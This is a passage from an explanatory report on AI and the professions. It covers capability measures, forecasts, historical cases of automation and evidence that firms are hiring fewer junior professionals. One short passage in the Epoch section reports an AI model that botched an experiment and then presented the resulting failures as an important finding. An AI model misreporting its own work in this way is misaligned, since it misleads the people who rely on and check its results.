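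The model assumes that a worker who gets the right answer can use it, and that a wrong answer does no harm beyond the wasted time. Customer support nearly fits these assumptions, because the agent can send a suggested reply unchanged. Running a shop doesn't, since the owner has to judge whether a suggestion suits the business and then carry it out. Most professional advice is probably somewhere in between. For example, a nurse may be able to follow an AI system's dosing advice safely but not recognise that the system has missed an unusual diagnosis.

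All of this evidence is early and comes from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current systems. Neither experiment tested AI that could carry out a long piece of work by itself.

### Which kind of AI do professions have now?

The best-known measure of what AI can do by itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and see which of them a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

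The time horizon of the best models working autonomously was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

At a 50 per cent success rate, someone else still has to check a lot of the work, and the time horizon estimates are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that METR had put one earlier model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, partly because the old ones had become too easy.

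AI does less well when success is a matter of judgement. In the same November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam thinks the time horizons give a misleading picture of ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared projections based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

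Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it, so the result does not mean that AI could do 65 per cent of the job.

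One mistake shows why a senior is still useful. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The error is easy to correct once someone notices it.

In November, Hong again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82 per cent. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in under a month. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre, so AI can sometimes fill a lower tier before the one above it.

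The way Epoch chose the tasks also helps explain why no model passed any of them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work.

Software today seems closest to the model's case of basic autonomous AI. AI agents do long stretches of the routine work, and experienced people decide what the agents should do and catch their mistakes. Medicine looks more like the non-autonomous case, largely because the law usually leaves decisions to clinicians. A law firm may have both, with AI reviewing documents by itself but only advising on strategy.

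However, no single level of knowledge describes current AI. In the model, anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one, but AI can finish three days of an engineer's work and then misread its own experiment. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls this pattern "jagged", meaning that AI often performs at expert level but has gaps where it falls well below human ability.

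Test scores vary just as much. *APEX Benchmarks*, the company Mercor's own set of tests, lists a top score of 75.5 per cent for AI agents on long tasks in banking, corporate law and consulting. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12 per cent on a harder set that also includes law and finance. The same AI may therefore be basic for one part of a profession and advanced for another, so a senior could gain on some tasks and lose on others.

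### If AI passes the best human

In the model, the best experts do well as long as AI falls slightly short of the best human. In the example, if AI could solve 99 per cent of problems, one expert could support 200 agents. But only people who know more than AI can give that support, and there are fewer of them as AI improves.

When AI can solve every problem, it no longer needs an expert's help. The best expert becomes one more agent who can solve everything, and in the example their pay drops from 2.00 to 1.00, below the 1.58 they earned before AI. Someone who can solve nothing alone earns 0.50, more than before. Pay becomes more equal and higher on average, and the people at the top of the professions lose most. Autor and Thompson's model has a similar sudden drop in pay.

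This fairly comfortable result holds only if there is unlimited work to do. Ide and Talamàs also consider a world with so much computing power that worthwhile work runs out. Everyone who knows less than AI then becomes unemployed, which includes all humans if AI has passed the best of them. The outcome would depend largely on how much more legal advice, software or medical care people want when it costs almost nothing.

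Forecasters disagree about how soon this could matter. On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicting that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics.

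Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. The two dates refer to slightly different events, since AI could match every expert some years before it took over all their work.

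Some forecasts for AI research are even shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that by the end of 2027 an AI company would probably rather rely on AIs alone for its research than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because computers can check a proof, and AI has been weakest on work that needs judgement. Law and medicine may therefore not follow on Patel's schedule, though the jump in Epoch's scores suggests that judgement may not hold AI back for long. The gap between Patel's date and Erdil's matters to anyone starting out now, because a lawyer who qualifies in 2027 and makes partner ten years later would do so seven years after Patel's date but three years before Erdil's.

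## What happened when earlier skilled services were automated?

Autor and Thompson's model and Ide and Talamàs's both depend on how much more work customers want when machines make it cheaper. Earlier automation provides some evidence of this. Bank teller jobs held up for decades after the cash machine arrived, while most young telephone operators' jobs disappeared almost as soon as a city got dial telephones.

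### Productivity, prices and jobs

The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives a simple way to work out whether automation adds jobs or removes them. Suppose each worker starts producing *A* times as much. The same output then needs only 1/*A* of the labour. If competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price also falls to 1/*A* of its old level, and customers buy *A*^*ε* times as much, where *ε* is the demand elasticity. The amount of labour therefore changes by a factor of

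*A*^*ε* / *A* = *A*^(*ε* − 1)

If productivity rises by 50 per cent, *A* is 1.5 and the price falls by a third. The effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of demand.

| Demand elasticity | Quantity sold | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +84% | +22% |
| 1 | +50% | No change |
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |

The formula applies the same productivity gain to all the labour in a service, but in a profession AI may speed up only one tier. Suppose half the price of a contract pays for associates' time and half for partners' time. AI makes the associates 50 per cent more productive, while partners spend as long on each contract as before. If the firm passes the saving on to clients, the price falls by only a sixth. With an elasticity of 1.5, clients then buy 31 per cent more contracts, so the firm needs 31 per cent more partner time and 12 per cent less associate time. If it keeps the saving as profit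 instead, it sells no more contracts and needs a third less associate time.

### When demand runs out

Bessen found that demand becomes less elastic as a product gets cheaper. At a high price, most possible uses are not worth paying for, so a price cut brings in many new ones. Once the price is low, people already have nearly all they want.

Suppose the most that clients will pay to have a contract checked is spread evenly between nothing and $1,000. At a price of $900, 10 per cent of them buy a check. If productivity rises by half and the price falls to $600, 40 per cent buy one, and firms need about 2.7 times as many staff. But if the price starts at $300, 70 per cent of clients are already buying. The same productivity gain then cuts the price to $200 and raises that share to only 80 per cent, so firms need 24 per cent fewer staff.

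Bessen's rough estimates for three American industries show the same pattern over much longer periods.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills took on more workers. By the middle of the twentieth century, "closets were full", as Bessen (2026) puts it in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*. Broad-cloth weaving employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports took some of those jobs, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand.

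Rapid technological progress is therefore good for jobs while plenty of demand is unmet, though it also uses up that demand sooner. Professional services probably differ a lot in how much unmet demand remains. Many people with a legal problem never see a lawyer, for example, but a household needs only one tax return a year, however cheap it gets.

### Choosing the cases

The five services below are useful comparisons because machines took over a well-defined part of each one's work at a roughly known time, with differing results. They are not a random sample, so how many of them survived doesn't indicate how likely other occupations are to survive. None has barriers to entry as high as those in medicine or law. This section omits software development and radiology because their automation is still under way.

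Bessen made a broader count, following the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census through to 2010. Most still existed in some form. Others had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a different technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen attributes only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. Machines took over parts of many other jobs during those sixty years.

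### Bank tellers

An American bank first installed a cash machine in 1969, on Long Island, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). By 2010 there were about 400,000 machines. Teller jobs rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, as Autor reported in a brief for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016).

Bessen argues that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. According to ATM Marketplace, a trade publication, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Together, these changes imply about 7 per cent fewer tellers in urban branches, so the new branches saved most, but perhaps not all, of the jobs that the machines would otherwise have removed.

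Banks also opened new branches because many states were relaxing their limits on branch banking in the 1980s and 1990s, as Conversable Economist points out. Much of the growth in teller jobs may have come before cash machines were common. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970. If that count is comparable with Autor's, the 1970s added far more teller jobs than the next thirty years did.

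The larger losses came after 2010. Teller employment has dropped by nearly 30 per cent since then and job adverts by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. Vanguard's chief economist argued in Fortune (2026) that the cash machine had automated a task, whereas mobile banking automated the entire trip to the bank. The share of customers who mainly used a branch fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2025. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, describe a rapid fall in the number of branches after nearly half a century of growth.

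The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13 per cent fall by 2035. Median pay is $43,030, about 16 per cent below the median for all US workers. The Bureau's list of tellers' duties still consists mostly of counting cash, taking cheques and recording transactions. Tellers did move to some extent from handling cash to solving customers' financial problems, as accounts of the cash machine often describe, but they normally refer customers who want a loan to a colleague.

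People can still get into a shrinking occupation. The Bureau expects 26,800 teller openings a year, all of them to replace people who leave.

### Loan officers

That colleague is often a loan officer. Loan officers usually need a degree, and their median pay of $76,690 is 78 per cent higher than tellers'. Computers have done part of their work since the 1950s, and Bessen dates the first fully automatic system for loan applications to 1972.

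Credit scoring went further. A credit score uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Before scoring spread, loan officers relied heavily on their impressions of the applicant, which were partly tacit knowledge. Lenders can now approve many standard applications automatically and leave officers to find borrowers, gather their documents and deal with unusual cases.

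Roughly 300,000 people still work as loan officers. According to Fortune, retail banking expanded and banks hired more loan officers, credit analysts and fraud specialists. This fits the idea that cheaper lending brought in more borrowers, but the effect of credit scoring is hard to isolate because the number of loan officers also rises and falls with the mortgage market.

Some tellers become loan officers, so the loss of teller jobs also removes one route into the better-paid tier, even though the work in that tier remains.

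### Telephone operators

In 1920 about 2 per cent of working women in America were telephone operators, and among young, white, American-born women the share was 4 per cent. They connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies what happened as AT&T, which ran most of the network, replaced the operators with dial telephones and mechanical switches.

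Dial service reached each city separately, and the final switch took only a few minutes. The timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not get it until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare cities that had switched with cities that had not. They found that when a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell immediately by 50 to 80 per cent. No increase in local calls could have saved these jobs, because a dialled call needed no operator.

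Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. This work was more complex, so the telephone companies gave it to better trained and more experienced women, who tended to be older. As with the accounting clerks, automation removed the easy part of the job and left a smaller, more skilled workforce.

Feigenbaum and Gross also traced individual operators from one census to the next, using genealogists' online family trees to follow women who changed their names at marriage. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators whose cities had switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be doing the same job, a fall of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had work were in occupations that paid roughly 5 per cent less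 than the ones they would otherwise have had.

Younger women lost the chance to become telephone operators, which may have removed an entry-level opening for 10 to 15 per cent of the generations most affected. Yet their employment rate did not fall. More of them became secretaries and typists, which paid about as well, or went into restaurant work, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for the young women now available, since most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. This adjustment worked less well in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

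### Travel agents

Travel agents once had access to the airlines' reservation systems, which customers could not easily get for themselves. Online booking opened the information in those systems to everyone from the mid-1990s. Airlines began to cut agents' commissions at about the same time, and in 2002 the large American carriers stopped paying standard commissions. The number of agents fell from about 124,000 in 2000 to roughly half that by the mid-2010s, even though people were flying more.

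The travel agents who remained moved towards cruises, business travel and complicated holidays, and many started charging customers a fee for advice. Demand for travel was growing, as demand for banking had been, but travellers no longer had to book through an agent. A profession could face the same problem if clients take their questions straight to an AI system. Giving the same system to the profession's junior staff would affect it differently.

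### Translators

Translation is the closest of the five cases to today's AI, because modern translation systems learn from examples. Translators have also faced competition from such systems for longer than most professionals. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* notes that Google first used the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, for translation in 2017.

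*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares American regions after Google Translate became available as a mobile app in 2010. The full study (Llanos-Paredes and Frey) covers 695 local labour markets. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more, and a further test of whether the app was the cause gave the same result. Demand for foreign language skills in other jobs fell too.

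Machine translation at first slowed the growth of translation jobs without reducing their number. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number of translators has since fallen markedly in the past five years, and that their share of American employment is almost 20 per cent below its peak. Pay has slipped too. Many translators now spend their time correcting machine drafts, work that clients tend to value less than translating from scratch.

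People almost certainly translate far more text than they did in 2010, so demand was elastic in the ordinary sense. But the new demand was mostly for translations of text such as menus, product reviews and messages that nobody would have paid a translator for. The Financial Times also argues that an inferior tool can hurt specialists long before it replaces them, because it takes some of the new work and lowers what clients think the rest is worth.

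### Did older and better-paid workers lose most?

The telephone operators who had been in the job longest suffered most from automation. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, looked for the same pattern across the American economy. If older and better-paid workers usually lose most from new technology, it would be a break with the past for AI to hurt junior workers most.

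The researchers compared the text of important patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They called a technology labour-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks, and labour-augmenting if it resembled the non-routine ones. They used tax and social security records to follow the earnings of people aged 25 to 55 from 1981 to 2016. The table uses the November 2025 revision and compares workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to a technology with workers at the median.

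| | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total wage bill in the exposed jobs, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of people already in those jobs, over five years | −2.2 to −2.9% | −1.0 to −1.7% |
| Which of them lost most | No clear pattern by age or pay | Over-35s and the better paid |
| Earnings of newcomers, relative to similar existing workers | No clear change | +2.4 to +4.1% |

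The effect on workers depends on the kind of technology. When it replaced labour, young and old workers lost about equally, as did high and low earners. When it made a job more productive, employers took on more people, but the existing experts often did worse. Workers paid less than their typical colleague were unaffected, while the top 5 per cent of earners in their job lost 4.6 per cent of their earnings. *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, an earlier version of the paper, separated the two kinds of technology less clearly and found losses at both the top and the bottom of the pay scale.

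Kogan and colleagues attribute the losses at the top to skills tied to one generation of technology. An experienced draughtsman, for instance, earned extra for years of practice at the drawing board. Design software raised demand for technical drawings but made that practice less valuable, and a newcomer who had learned the software could compete on equal terms.

These averages include large losses for a few workers. High exposure to labour-saving technology made workers 1.1 percentage points more likely to both leave their employer and suffer a steep fall in earnings, and these cases account for about half of the average effect. Other workers in the same industry tended to gain.

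The study is weaker evidence about juniors than it first appears, because it leaves out everyone under 25 and its "newcomers" are mostly people who moved from another industry. A graduate who never got a first job would not appear in it. Similarly, a study of existing workers' pay would have found the earnings that older telephone operators lost but missed the job openings that younger women lost.

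If AI follows the earlier pattern, senior professionals whose skills are tied to the old way of working should be at risk too. But they may adapt more easily this time, because they can instruct an AI system in ordinary language and already know how to check a junior's work.

### A technology that learns tacit skills

Autor (2015) argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that earlier computers made people's problem-solving, adaptability and creativity more valuable. The telephone operators who kept their jobs moved to this kind of work. AI may be able to do it too, so this part of the historical record is the least reliable guide to AI's effects.

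Credit scoring and machine translation both reproduced judgements that experts had found hard to put into words, but they affected jobs differently. Loan officers kept a role because banks still wanted someone to deal with borrowers, and there were more borrowers. Translators lost work because customers could use the machine themselves. In these two cases, the effect on jobs seems to have depended more on whether customers still needed to go through a person than on whether the machine had learned a tacit skill.

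Neither case is much of a guide to a machine that can learn many such skills at once. A young woman who could not become a telephone operator could become a typist, because nothing was automating offices at the same time. A junior developer who looks for work in finance or law today may find AI doing the entry-level tasks there too. The change could also be much faster this time. AT&T did not finish converting its network to dial telephones until 1978, and up to 40 per cent of operators left each year anyway, so the company could shed many jobs without dismissing anyone.

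Bessen's formula assumes that each unit of output still needs some human work. If it needs none, extra demand won't create jobs. In 2019 he thought that point was some way off, partly because AI still failed badly at much of what people do. He applied his analysis only to the next ten or twenty years, because he thought that after that many markets might be saturated and AI might replace whole occupations. His analysis could therefore stop being a good guide as early as 2029.

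## Are firms already hiring fewer junior professionals because of AI?

American payroll records show that employers have been hiring fewer young people into occupations highly exposed to AI since about November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused, because interest rates rose that same year, many offices had recently moved to remote work, and the graduates looking for jobs had spent part of their education in lockdown.

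### The payroll evidence

The latest figures come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. For the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure and counted how many people of each age worked in them.

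The study found no widespread displacement. After November 2022, employment grew by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among the youngest workers, however, employment trends in more and less exposed occupations diverged.

| Employment of workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 100 | 89 |
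| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

If young people's jobs in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, the first row would also have reached 110. The actual figure is 19 per cent lower. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Workers aged 35 to 49 had no such shortfall, and their numbers in the exposed occupations rose by about 10 per cent.

The 19 per cent figure is a gap between two groups of young workers, not the share of jobs that AI has destroyed. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the exposed occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would have eliminated little more than 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample, too few to stand out in national totals.

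Age is also only a rough guide to tier, and the exposed occupations include receptionists and office clerks as well as junior professionals. In occupations where over 70 per cent of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell by similar amounts in more and less exposed jobs. The gap between more and less exposed jobs was clearest in occupations where under 30 per cent of workers have a degree. Young graduates' employment in professional work is therefore falling, but AI exposure does little to explain which professions it is falling in.

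The American Community Survey, a large government household survey, shows a much smaller gap than ADP's payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the payroll data but by only 2 points in the survey, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, the sector that includes law firms and software companies, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's jobs growing faster in the more exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference. For now, the payroll result is safer to apply to law and software than to medicine.

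Government employment records offer some support. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Tucker of the US Census Bureau compared industries by workers' age and exposure to AI and found a similar pattern, with fewer young people entering exposed work.

### Hiring, pay and the kind of knowledge

In the ADP data, the number of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen because firms have hired fewer of them. Young workers in these occupations have become less likely to leave since 2022, and their departures have fallen at least as much as those of other young workers. So far the decline has mainly hurt people who were not hired, and most of those who already had jobs have kept them.

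A general slowdown in hiring could produce some of this by itself, since young people are the ones who need to be hired. It might hurt exposed occupations more because they often require a degree, so more of their workers start after age 22. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that need no degree, and among 18-to-21-year-olds.

AI has had little apparent effect on base pay. Among young workers, starting salaries show no clear link with AI exposure. For those who stayed with the same firm, pay rose slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but the same was true of older workers. These figures exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed occupations.

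Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, found instead that starting pay for juniors fell by 6.3 per cent at exposed firms relative to the least exposed ones, while senior pay held steady or rose. However, a statistical model estimated many of the salaries from job adverts, official labour filings and workers' online reports. The new juniors at exposed firms also had less education than before, so part of the drop may reflect a change in who was hired rather than lower pay for the same kind of person. ADP's records of what employers actually paid are better evidence on pay.

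How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. Where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more. The link weakened steadily with age. Where people more often worked on tasks with the AI, employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster.

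Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. They scored each occupation's codified knowledge by the education it requires and its use of subjects such as mathematics and law. They scored tacit knowledge by the experience and on-the-job training required. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that relied more on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that relied more on tacit knowledge. Only the result for experienced workers held when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. The result for young people did not hold partly because the codified knowledge score is based on required education, so its effect is hard to separate from that of education itself.

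### Firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, last revised May 2026) compares firms instead of occupations. It uses LinkedIn profiles covering 2015 to early 2025 for about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. An algorithm from the data company Revelio Labs put each job into one of seven ranks, and the researchers counted the bottom two as junior.

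To find out which firms had adopted AI, the researchers searched almost 200 million job adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering". They then used a language model to pick out, from the 603,000 matching adverts, about 132,000 for "GenAI integrators", people who would build AI into the firm's own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one of these adverts. The 10,433 adopters were under 4 per cent of the firms but had 16 per cent of the jobs.

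Hosseini and Lichtinger then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose junior staff fall from 100 to 93 at adopters and rise from 100 to 102 at other firms. The estimated effect is −7 minus 2, or −9 per cent. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. The estimate is correct only if junior employment would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups, and it did move in parallel from 2015 to 2022.

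From the start of 2023 it diverged. The table gives the main estimate and three variations.

| Comparison | Change in junior employment |
|---|---|
| Adopters against other firms, after six quarters | −9% |
| The same, measured relative to seniors at the same firm | −9% |
| Highly exposed junior jobs against less exposed ones at adopters, relative to other firms, by early 2025 | −7% |
| Adopters before and after their first AI advert, relative to other firms, after eight quarters | −8% |

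Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm rules out any shock that hit the whole firm. Measuring the change from the date of each firm's first advert helps rule out events that hit every adopter on the same date. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters than at other firms since 2015, with no visible change after ChatGPT's release.

The fall came from reduced hiring, as in the payroll data. Juniors at firms that adopted AI became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted. The fall was larger for graduates of mid-ranking universities than for graduates of the most and least prestigious ones.

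Adopters are unusual firms, however. They average 546 employees, against 108 at other firms, and over half are in information or professional services. Hosseini and Lichtinger allowed for trends in each industry and found no sign that junior employment at adopters was more sensitive to interest rates, but a big software company may still differ from a small one in ways these checks miss. And if juniors whom adopters turned away found work at other firms, the comparison would overstate the loss of junior jobs in the economy. A firm whose staff use ChatGPT without any special recruitment counts as a non-adopter, which biases the comparison towards understating the loss.

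The fall began surprisingly early, within months of ChatGPT's release and before most of the adopters had posted their first AI job advert. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to take over junior tasks and cut hiring in advance because that is cheaper than later layoffs, but they cannot test this with their data. If firms overestimated what AI would soon do, some of the junior jobs may come back.

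In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the ADP researchers gave a more cautious account of the early decline. After they adjusted for firm-wide changes, the fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. They attributed the decline before then at least partly to causes other than AI. With that adjustment, their results have also become more sensitive to how they process the data.

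### How AI can help juniors and still reduce demand for them

Seniority-biased technological change lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones. This idea seems to conflict with experiments in which AI helped novices most, such as the one with customer-support agents. Hosseini and Lichtinger reconcile the two by separating three effects on how much junior labour a firm needs.

AI takes over some junior tasks completely, which reduces demand for juniors. It also makes juniors faster at the tasks they keep. If a firm needs its tasks in fairly fixed proportions, it then needs fewer juniors, because extra first drafts are no use if partners don't have time to check them. Juniors with AI may also take over some tasks from seniors, which is the only one of the three effects that clearly increases demand for juniors.

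The effect of greater speed has nearly the same form as Bessen's formula. If juniors become a fraction *δ* more productive, the junior time needed for each remaining task changes by a factor of

(1 + *δ*)^(*σ* − 1)

where *σ* measures how easily the firm can replace one task with more of another. If juniors become 50 per cent more productive and *σ* is 0.5, the firm needs 18 per cent less junior time per task. A further reduction comes from AI making other parts of the work cheaper.

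This calculation assumes that the firm's total output stays the same, so it leaves out the extra customers that lower prices might attract. In earlier cases of automation, such customers saved many jobs.

Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for these effects in job adverts from a sample of about 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became rarer in AI adopters' adverts for juniors but not in their adverts for seniors. Tasks that had mostly belonged to seniors did not move into junior adverts. Both results fit a fall in demand for juniors, although the first is only marginally significant when juniors are analysed alone.

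### Working from home

The strongest rival explanation is remote work. Juniors need supervision and learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions. Both are harder at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has a reason to hire people who already know the job.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that the jobs people can do at home are largely the ones that AI can help with. Across occupations, the correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. A study that measures only AI exposure could therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

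They tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed each cause separately, the junior share of new hires fell by around 5 percentage points in occupations two standard deviations higher in exposure to either AI or remote work. When they analysed both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

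They compared financial analysts, who can often work remotely, with construction carpenters, who cannot. By 2025 the junior share of new hires had fallen by about five percentage points among financial analysts relative to carpenters, with seniors hired instead. They also looked at what firms actually did, and found that those that had advertised remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire a smaller share of juniors.

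When two causes are so closely correlated, a statistical test tends to favour the one researchers measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran almost the same test on the ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of hires. They also found that exposed young workers lost ground in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. One difference is that they defined juniors by age, whereas the main comparison in *The Broken Ladder* used ranks from Revelio.

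The timing offers evidence both for and against AI as the cause. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that adverts for juniors in AI-exposed occupations began to fall behind those for seniors in 2021–22, and that the trend did not change when ChatGPT came out. Remote-work exposure accounted for the difference that a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to ChatGPT. But the payroll gap was still widening in 2026, long after the main shift to remote work.

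Both causes may also act together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier research that found firms that had adopted remote work were more likely to adopt AI later. A manager who already sends a junior written instructions and gets a document back may find it fairly easy to send the instructions to an AI system instead.

Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market. They see their finding as a reason for optimism, since firms can learn to supervise and train juniors remotely. If AI were the main cause, they think helping young workers would take more drastic policies.

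### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates discourage hiring, but they affect construction more than most office work, and occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to rates. Allowing for interest rates barely changes the payroll estimate, and the gap kept growing after rates stabilised and then fell. The available measure of sensitivity is from before 2020 and does not separate young workers from older ones, but interest rates look like the weakest of the rival explanations.

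Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between young people in the most and least exposed fifths was 9 percentage points instead of 18. Schools and universities may have taught less during the pandemic, which would make recent graduates less attractive to employers regardless of AI. But if AI replaces the codified knowledge that a degree provides, education is part of how AI affects employment, and controlling for it removes some of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

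The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 because people could continue the work from home, so some later decline was to be expected. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, but the remaining 17 still need an explanation.

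### Other countries and other measures

The Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues, as Hosseini and Lichtinger summarise it, matches the American results most closely. It found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, while employment of workers over 50 rose slightly.

Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to official employment records and, according to Lambert and Schindler, found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. This is strong evidence against large early losses for people in work, but weaker evidence about hiring, because someone a firm never hired has no earnings or hours there that could fall.

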